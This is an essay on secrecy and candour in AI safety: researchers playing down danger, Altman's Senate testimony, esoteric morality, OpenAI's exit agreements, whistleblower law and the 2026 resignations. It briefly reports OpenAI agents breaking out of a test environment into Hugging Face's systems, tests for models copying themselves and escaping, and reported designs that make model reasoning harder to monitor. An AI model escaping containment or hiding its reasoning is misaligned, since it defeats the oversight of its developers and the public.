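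In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend instead that AI developers store sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date of each one. They also recommend a review board drawn from the developer's safety and security teams, and a questionnaire about catastrophic risks to complete before publishing anything. They favour caution because a developer can release a secret later but can't take back a publication. MIRI had noted, however, that the later a result comes out, the less time other people have to build on it.

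Dated records would let researchers prove later that they had found something first, as with the fission papers withheld in 1940. Someone who claimed to have secret reasons for expecting AGI soon could also write them down and store them, so that others could judge them once they were safe to share.

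## Playing down the danger to keep influence

MIRI kept its research private but said publicly how dangerous it thought AI was. Other people who fear AI have kept quiet about their fear so that politicians and companies would keep listening to them. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) called this lying. Connor Leahy headed Conjecture, the startup with the written secrecy policy, and Gabriel Alfour worked with him. Both wanted all progress towards AGI to stop.

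### The argument for speaking tactically

Leahy and Alfour had discussed a halt with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They wrote that too many of them reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that isn't feasible.
2. I should therefore argue for something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. If I say something that sounds extreme, people will take my feasible proposals less seriously.
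4. So I should be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

This is the political version of the influence-first argument, applied to a person's own opinions. Most of it is harmless, because someone who thinks a halt is impossible can ask for safety tests instead and still say they would have preferred a halt. Only the claim about credibility gives them a reason not to mention that preference.

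Leahy and Alfour answered that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They also thought it was a bad strategy because it made it harder for others to speak openly. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer promises stricter safeguards as its models become more capable. They claimed that many safety researchers praised these policies far more loudly than they mentioned their private belief that all AGI progress should stop. When Leahy and Alfour asked people to support a halt, they kept hearing that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, had described its version of the policy as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. But the policy is not a true middle ground if many of its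 supporters secretly favor a moratorium.

They accepted that an honest person would lose influence at first, so they proposed that people speak out together. ARC and Open Philanthropy would announce that in a sane world all AGI progress should stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at the developers would then say the same, followed by any company leaders who agreed, and all of them would coordinate against whoever kept racing.

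The plan works only if those people hold the belief. Leahy and Alfour claimed that they did, based on private conversations with people they mostly didn't name. They also wrote that many heads of AGI companies would privately admit that progress should stop, but wouldn't say so publicly because it would hurt their ability to race. Readers had no way to check this.

### Silence, disagreement and second-best policies

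The most damaging reply was that many of the accused disagreed with calls for a halt, so they weren't concealing a wish for one. Leahy and Alfour had called Christiano's silence the loudest of all. He replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and pointed to a post he had written the week before. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause could reduce the risk significantly if the world were united behind it, which it wasn't. He also thought a pause in the West alone might backfire, because computing hardware would pile up in the meantime and development would move to countries with laxer rules. Another commenter thought responsible scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator made them compulsory and implemented them well.

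Other replies defended people who did prefer a halt but argued for less. One commenter compared them to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaigns for $15 because it might pass. This is honest as long as they don't misstate their preference elsewhere. Another would have pressed a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, and was happy to say so publicly, but didn't see why everyone had to say the same.

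People also argued at length about the word "lying". In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour defined a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, including omissions and even accidents. Commenters pointed out that on this definition a president lies by not disclosing the details of secret weapons, and so does a person who forgets to mention in a short chat that they take iron supplements. Alfour himself thought it acceptable for a famous person to lie about being gay. If the word covers all these cases, calling something a lie no longer settles whether it is wrong.

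It is more useful to distinguish between withholding, misleading and lying. People withhold a belief when they don't mention it, mislead when they say true things to create a false impression, and lie when they state something they believe to be false. The reasoning that Leahy and Alfour attacked rules out lying but allows the other two, and misleading can do as much damage as lying.

Some readers also objected to the accusation of bad faith. A colleague of Christiano's argued that such an accusation makes further discussion impossible, because nobody can take the accused person's words at face value. Commenters also wanted to know who was behind Control AI, an anonymous campaign against responsible scaling policies that had sent a truck with a video screen around Parliament Square in London. Its website later named the director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. One commenter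 defended the anonymity, saying that political campaigners can have good reasons to avoid retaliation. Still, it was hard to square with a demand that other people state their beliefs in public.

### Altman's worst fear

Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 is a good test of these distinctions. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He plainly meant extinction, because he thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to destroy every human.

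Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read the sentence back to Sam Altman. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, his own biggest long-term nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman answered about jobs, calling GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and saying he was very optimistic about how great future jobs would be.

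Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic testifying beside Altman, said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal gave Altman another chance to answer. Altman replied that his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong".

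Although nothing he said in this exchange was clearly false, his first answer was misleading because he let the chairman's mistake stand and replied as if it were correct. In his second answer, he withheld something he had been asked for directly, since "significant harm" could mean anything from a bad recession to the death of everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that he "mostly avoided specifics". One forum commenter called it a lie of omission and argued that the head of the world's leading AI company should give an elected government his full estimate of the risk when it asks.

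Altman has a reasonable defence. Blumenthal had the sentence about humanity's existence in front of him, so Altman wasn't hiding a fact. Later in the hearing he proposed an agency to license the most capable models, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, which suggest that jobs weren't his main worry. Two weeks afterwards he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so any concealment of his fear was brief and incomplete. He may also have grown less worried since 2015, although in January 2023 he had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Still, the senators would write any law, and he gave them a vaguer idea of the danger than he had given the readers of his blog.

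A case from another Senate hearing is harder to judge. Senator Gary Peters asked about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, said "I don't know". Some commenters thought he was avoiding the question. Others thought Peters was asking how soon such risks would arrive, which nobody knew. A speaker who doesn't know the answer can be both honest and informative by saying so and then giving their best guess.

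### May a moral rule be secret?

Philosophers have long argued about whether an act can be right only because it stays secret. In *Lying* (1978) and *Secrets* (1982), Sissela Bok argued that a lie always needs a justification but a secret may not, because people need some control over what others know about them. She was more suspicious of secrets kept by people with power over others. She also wanted would-be liars to ask whether they could defend the lie publicly to reasonable people, including those they meant to deceive.

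Immanuel Kant had proposed a stricter test in 1795. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the person acting couldn't announce the principle behind it. If the principle works only while it stays secret, or if announcing it would turn everyone against the plan, he thought the plan must threaten them unjustly. One of his examples is a state that means to break its promises whenever its safety requires it to. If its ruler said so openly, no other state would ally with it.

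Kant added that passing the test proves little, because someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide their plans. A developer far enough ahead of everyone else could announce that it intended to decide the world's future and still go ahead.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, disagreed with Kant. Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness it produces, which can depend on whether the act is secret. Sidgwick concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* that it may be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. This doctrine is now known as esoteric morality. He saw that it applied to itself, and wrote that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

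Sidgwick's limits on the doctrine matter more here than the doctrine itself. He thought a conscientious person would very rarely be in a position to use it. Someone who lies while relying on everyone else to be truthful needs a reason to think the others won't lie too. In a community of enlightened utilitarians nobody would have such a reason, because the others would reason the same way and reach the same conclusion. AI safety researchers are a small group who read much the same things, and many of them reason in roughly this way. If one of them finds the case for speaking tactically convincing, many others probably do too. Sidgwick also warned that concealment weakens a person's own habit of telling the truth, and that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for its members, it usually does so for their convenience.

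The best-known modern defence is De Lazari-Radek and Singer's *Secrecy in consequentialism*. Suppose that well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare, but that hardly anyone would respond to such a demand and some would give up on morality altogether. Asking for 10% of income might raise far more money. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that it would then be right to call for 10% in public, give more oneself, and tell the truth privately to the few who could live up to it.

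This looks a lot like asking a legislature for safety reports while telling friends that the whole enterprise should stop. But the donors in the example lose nothing they had a claim to, and the philosopher who misleads them gives away more money than they do. Employees who play down a danger are usually still paid by the developer, and the people they mislead bear part of the risk.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He objected to the idea of an elite who know the true principles managing a population who don't. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that it is hard to show that paternalism and hypocrisy are always wrong. They have a point about extreme cases, but Williams's objection is strongest where the elite chose itself and nobody can remove it, which is roughly how critics describe the leaders of AI companies.

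Brad Hooker argues that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know and teach, partly so that people can justify their behaviour to each other. He notes in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances, so in practice the two sides disagree mainly about rare cases. If Leahy and Alfour encountered tactical speech about AI as often as they said, it isn't a rare case.

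Once people know that someone approves of useful concealment, they may doubt that he means what he says, as happened to Singer later in his career. The economist Bryan Caplan debated him and noticed that he now asked people to give only about 10% of their income, without explaining why he had dropped his older, much more demanding standard. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan wrote that it was "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. A commenter replied that Singer had merely changed his emphasis, which may well be right. But Singer can no longer easily prove it, because a sincere moderate and a tactical one would say the same thing. AI researchers with a reputation for speaking tactically have the same problem when they say that a risk is small.

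### Announcing the policy in advance

A policy passes the publicity test if a person could still follow it even if everyone affected knew about it. The information itself can stay secret as long as the policy is public. MIRI's secrecy policy passes because it worked just as well after MIRI announced it.

Withholding a belief can also pass the test. A biosecurity specialist could tell a senator, "I'm here to talk about engineered viruses, and I'll leave out my other worries about AI unless you ask." The senator then knows to ask. The specialist would fail only if they planned to dodge the question.

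Misleading emphasis works only while the audience is unaware of it. A researcher who fears losing control of superintelligent AI might talk to politicians only about bioweapons, so that they will take this for the main worry. If the researcher announced the plan, the politicians would draw the right conclusion and the plan would fail. De Lazari-Radek and Singer retell an older example from Bok's book. In a Catholic textbook of medical ethics, Charles McFadden told nurses how to answer a feverish patient who asks for their temperature and might be alarmed by the truth. The nurse could say that it was normal today, and silently add that this meant normal for someone in the patient's condition. A patient who had read the textbook would learn nothing from the answer.

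Lying nearly always stops working once everyone knows about the practice, although Sidgwick gives a good exception. He imagines a voter who lies when asked how they voted in a secret ballot. This would still work if everyone knew that voters may lie, because distrust of their answers only helps to keep the ballot secret. The questioner also had no right to know. In contrast, a senator who asks the head of an AI company how dangerous the technology is has about as good a claim to a true answer as anyone could have.

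Altman's answer about jobs fails the test, though less badly than a lie would have. He could hardly have told Blumenthal beforehand, "If you misread my warning about extinction as a warning about jobs, I'll go along with it," because Blumenthal would have rephrased the question. The campaigner who wants $20 and asks for $15 passes easily, as does someone who asks for safety reports and admits wanting a halt.

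People can pass the test by describing their policy too generously. "I use my judgement about what to say" would pass however widely it was publicised, but it permits almost anything. The description therefore has to include whatever the listener would most want to know.

### Ten experts who say nothing

One person who keeps quiet about the danger may do little harm. The harm is greater when many people keep quiet for the same reason and an audience takes their silence as evidence that the danger is small.

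Suppose that ten experts all privately think a danger is serious. A listener starts out undecided, at 50%. The listener assumes that an expert who is worried speaks up 30% of the time, that one who isn't worried raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and that each decides independently. Every expert who speaks then multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by 0.30/0.05, or 6. Every silent one multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If k experts speak,

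odds = 6^k × 0.74^(10 − k).

| Experts who speak | Listener's estimate that the danger is serious |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 96% |

If none of the experts speaks, the listener becomes almost sure that there is nothing to worry about. A listener who knew that they were keeping quiet for tactical reasons would learn nothing from their silence and would still put the chance of danger at 50%. The listener who doesn't know this ends up much less worried than if there had been no experts at all.

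Now suppose that an expert who speaks loses one unit of influence, that the listener will act only if the estimate rises above 50%, and that each expert gains ten units if the listener acts. An expert who speaks alone loses a unit and raises the estimate only to 28%, so the listener does not act. Each expert therefore has a good reason to stay quiet as long as the others do. If any two spoke together, the listener would act and each of the two would gain nine units overall, but they would first have to discover that they agreed. The other eight would each gain ten units without losing any influence, so each expert would also prefer to let others speak.

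The numbers are invented, and the effect would be smaller with a more suspicious listener. But the example shows why Leahy and Alfour wanted a joint announcement, and why the first person to speak often looks like a crank. It also shows that an expert can be right that speaking alone would hurt them and do no good, and still contribute to the problem.

### Does candour cost influence?

Nate Soares, who had announced MIRI's secrecy policy in 2018, thinks that people greatly overestimate how much they lose by being candid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that if a speaker treats the idea that AI could kill everyone as embarrassing, listeners will too. He thought that people who talk about a milder worry than their real one waste the meeting, confuse their audience and often sound fishy.

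He recalled a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official, who had apparently also been waiting for others to speak openly, replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start wiping out humanity in as little as three years.

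Soares's main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most of the AI researchers and elected officials they asked declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had been willing to do so in public when Soares wrote, evidently because they still thought candour would harm them.

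Soares and a friend also disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, the friend, who had helped write it, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He pointed out that national politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary growing industry, and argued that if people really expected everyone to die, asking for annual reports would look suspicious. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both theories.

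A critic in the comments thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had thought so too at the time, but had expected a blunter bill to do more good for the public conversation. So even he seems to have expected candour to have a drawback in the short run. The critic also argued that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. If so, the warm response to the book in 2025 doesn't show that speaking plainly would have worked in 2023, a point Soares's friend also made.

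A technical researcher, commenting on *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, said the policy professionals he met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. He thought their silence would eventually defeat its purpose, because nobody listens to a person who reaches a powerful position without ever having expressed an opinion.

All of this evidence is anecdotal, and most of it comes from people who had already taken a side. An advocacy group could cheaply collect better evidence by sending each legislator's office one of two briefings at random, identical except that one discusses extinction, and comparing how many offices in each group agree to a second meeting.

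### The public warnings of 2026

In September 2026 senior people at the leading developers publicly said much of what Leahy and Alfour had accused them of hiding. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Leahy and Alfour had asked for almost the same number in their imagined press release three years earlier. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Amodei has also called for developers to pace frontier development.

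These statements show that a person can voice such views from a senior position at a frontier developer and still be heard. They are weaker evidence that this was possible in 2023. By the time the statements were made, AI had become far more capable, and OpenAI's own agents had recently broken out of their test environment and into another company's systems, so the same words sounded less like science fiction. Earlier speakers may also have made it easier for later ones, as in the example of the ten experts, in which case the people who waited until it was easier to speak were relying on others to speak first.

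Journalists quote Pachocki and Hubinger partly because of the jobs they hold, so a supporter of the influence-first argument could count their warnings as a success. But the warnings support the argument only if the two would have lost those jobs, or never got them, had they spoken earlier, and nobody has shown that. A junior researcher or an analyst at a small policy nonprofit might have much more to lose by speaking out.

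Being heard also doesn't guarantee a slowdown. That same week the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. The people whom Leahy and Alfour criticised may therefore have been right that a halt was politically out of reach, but they may not have needed to hide that they wanted one.

Some companies may have moved their tactical messaging from speeches to lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill, but it should then be able to say publicly what audit law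 it would accept.

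## Employees bound to silence, and those who spoke

People who left OpenAI before May 2024 could lose millions of dollars if they criticised the company. They had much less choice about what they said than researchers who choose to play down the danger from AI to keep their influence.

### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled the holder to a share of the company's future profits. The units vested, or became the employee's property, after a period of work. Most people think of vested equity as pay they have already earned, but under one line of the employment contract, employees who left would lose even their vested units if they refused to sign a "general release", which most people would take to mean a promise not to sue. According to a commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, that line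 was the only warning staff had of what they would later have to sign.

The agreement they received on leaving went much further. Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity. Hasnain, a blogger, reproduces part of a separation letter that set a 60-day deadline. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a second article by Piper, who found two cases in which the papers expired after seven days.

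The commenter, who hadn't seen the contracts, thought the agreement was completely unenforceable because an employer can't normally add surprise terms to a deal without offering something in return. That may be right, but a former employee could only find out by breaking the agreement and risking millions of dollars in court.

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman apologised, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Business Insider reports that Altman had signed documents in April 2023 that gave OpenAI's holding company sweeping powers over this equity. The signatures make it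 harder to believe that the two men didn't know, but they don't prove that either was lying, because executives sign plenty of documents they haven't read closely.

OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. A former employee explains in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that people released from the ban were still bound not to mention that it had existed. This person asked for and received the company's permission to talk about it, but others may have kept quiet without asking.

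The agreement fails the publicity test. It lasted about five years in secret, and OpenAI abandoned it within days of the public finding out. It also made the silence of former staff misleading, because an outsider who saw dozens of people leave without complaint might reasonably have concluded that they had nothing to complain about.

### Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which left him free to disclose that it existed. Piper reported that he gave up what would probably have been a huge sum, although OpenAI's later promise not to cancel units covered him too.

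In June he and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

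1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. It will provide a way for staff to raise such concerns anonymously and verifiably with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise these concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

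The fourth is the most controversial, since it would sometimes let one employee decide that the public should see something the company wants to hide. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. A trade secret would help another organisation copy the system. Confidential information is anything non-public, including internal arguments and details of safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. An employee can often reveal that a safety test went badly without helping anyone build the model.

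Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The complaint is fair from a reader's point of view, because vague warnings are hard to check. But the signatories were asking for permission to give details, and anyone still bound by a confidentiality agreement would have taken a large risk by giving them before getting that permission.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

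Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general statute forbids retaliation against employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation, whether they report it to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. New York also protects employees who report serious dangers to public health or safety.

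Many of the practices that frighten AI researchers are legal. A company breaks no general law by training a model it doesn't know how to control, or by giving its safety team a week to test something that needs a month, so an employee who reported either would have had little protection under the California statute.

California tried to fill this gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which Governor Newsom approved in September 2025. Under the law, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as a threat to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

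Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, which employees can use if they believe in good faith that the danger exists. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries. Such summaries might have helped OpenAI's board, which learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

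The main limits are who can speak and to whom. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a danger while making a model faster may not qualify. The general statute would still protect that engineer for telling the government about a suspected breach of SB 53, because a breach would be a violation of law. Neither provision gives anyone a right to tell journalists or the public. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the requirement to tell staff about their rights, but thinks the protections fall short.

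Federal law has moved more slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would cover reports of dangers to public safety as well as breaches of federal law. In early December 2026, politicians and companies were still arguing over what a federal AI law should contain and whether it should override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through the five principles Amodei wants in any federal bill. They include outside audits and embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with employee-like access, but none is about whistleblowers. Amodei does oppose overriding state law in most areas, which would help preserve California's protections.

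### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep their staff from talking freely. An employee can take a valuable method to a rival, and one with the right access could help a foreign government steal a model's weights, much as Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. A company that expects leaks may also tell fewer of its own people about its work, leaving fewer colleagues to notice mistakes. And if any of several thousand employees can decide alone to publish a dangerous result, one who underestimates the danger may publish it even if most of the others would not, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

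A recent leak shows that disclosure can also hurt safety work. In the autumn of 2026, The Information reported on supposed new AI designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three OpenAI safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. A company that hears its rival may be abandoning monitoring has a reason to do the same.

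OpenAI had fired all three at the beginning of October. It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. They denied being the source of the leak, and each described a different situation:

- **Tomek Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said OpenAI told him that he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as part of his work.
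- **Mikita Balesni** was discussing the limits on hard-to-monitor designs with other companies. He said that senior people supported this and that he removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- **Jasmine Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said the department failed to do so, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

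Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It didn't say publicly what each of them had done wrong, so outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI might have trouble proving its case without discussing the information it wanted to protect.

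The three asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be useful regardless of who was right. Their former colleagues would then know what was allowed, and OpenAI could punish real breaches without seeming to punish dissent.

The case for confidentiality supports fairly strict rules about technical details, but not OpenAI's old exit agreement, which also restricted opinions based entirely on public facts. A former employee can say that a company is moving too fast without revealing technical details to its rivals. SB 53 avoids most of the danger from leaks by sending reports to officials, who can keep them confidential but may not know enough about AI to judge them.

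### The departures of 2026

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI from 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He researched ways to make models more capable, and resigned on 8 September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed this, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. This is the second premise of the influence-first argument. Coxon was also frightened by the models that Anthropic was about to train.

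Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with much of what he said. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their support made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee.

Within a month, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes his essay in The Atlantic, in which he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.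 He wanted AI companies to run with the rigour of nuclear power plants. OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen its safety measures.

Robinson's reports were among OpenAI's main disclosures about risk, but the public learned what he thought of the company's culture only when he left. Outsiders can't learn from published test results whether the people who ran the tests think the company is being careful enough.

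SB 53 would have done little to protect Coxon's or Robinson's public statements. Coxon's job was to improve capabilities, so he probably wasn't a covered employee, and he spoke to the public on X rather than to a recipient listed in the law. Robinson probably was covered, but The Atlantic isn't a listed recipient. Korbak's job also seems to fit the definition of a covered employee, but METR isn't a listed recipient either, because it is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

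### Inside or outside?

On 8 October Bengio (2026), whose research helped create deep learning, publicly appealed to safety-minded staff at the frontier companies to leave. He conceded that they have far more information and resources inside than they would outside, but argued that their work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also admitted that he had once played down some colleagues' warnings so he could keep doing the work he loved. He said he wasn't judging those who stay, but asked them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may end in disaster.

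Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design and wants to hire these people, so he has an interest in the answer, though he may still be right. LawZero and similar organisations give employees who leave AI developers somewhere to use what they know.

The best evidence for staying comes from Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI said its positions came mainly from what it was seeing in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also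 reacting to a public backlash. The employees may therefore be overstating their influence, but they probably had some.

Top AI researchers have influence because very few people can do the most advanced research, and rival companies will pay them hundreds of millions of dollars. They can threaten to leave, but the threat is useful only while they are still there. A junior safety researcher has much less of this power. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises interviews in which former employees said that their leaders listened attentively, promised to change and then didn't.

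The effect of leaving also depends on the employee's work. Losing a capabilities researcher may slow the company down a little, or at least means it has to find a replacement, but after losing a safety researcher it may go just as fast with fewer people looking for problems. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for people like Coxon than for people whose work would catch a dangerous failure, unless the company ignores what they find or uses their presence to reassure the public.

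Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. Benton doubts that governments will restrain AI "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". At METR he can help make it visible and still use much of what he learned at Anthropic. But evaluators can see only what the companies show them, so this option depends on access that an employee can't secure by resigning.

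Job candidates can also put pressure on companies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says rivals almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Mowshowitz likes this, but worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired.

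## Anthropic: building at the frontier in order to steer it

Amodei's request to new recruits is a small part of his strategy. He and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thought the danger from AI depended heavily on who built it and how. He argued that a careful company could make AI safer for everyone than it would be without that company.

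This is most of the influence-first argument, except that Amodei doesn't claim to need secrecy. He expects to gain influence by building very good models, and he plans to use that influence partly by publishing.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top" and describes several ways it can work. Anthropic publishes a safety technique and other companies adopt it. Its recruits tell the companies they turned down about its responsible practices. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which should help the public oversee the industry. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to agree to anything. He accepts that ordinary competition pushes standards down.

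He also admits that the strategy has a serious drawback. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Better models give Anthropic more influence over safety but may leave everyone less time to work on it.

A lot therefore depends on how much being first adds. In October Amodei wrote that the strategy was "hugely more effective" at the frontier, but he wrote in a footnote to the November essay that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic's best example suggests that it can work quite well. When Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI had the leading model, and OpenAI copied the idea within months. If second place is nearly as good, Anthropic could have most of the influence while doing less to speed up the race. Mowshowitz makes this objection, and also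 thinks that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. In that case, rivals who copied everything Anthropic does would be building superintelligence faster without making it safe.

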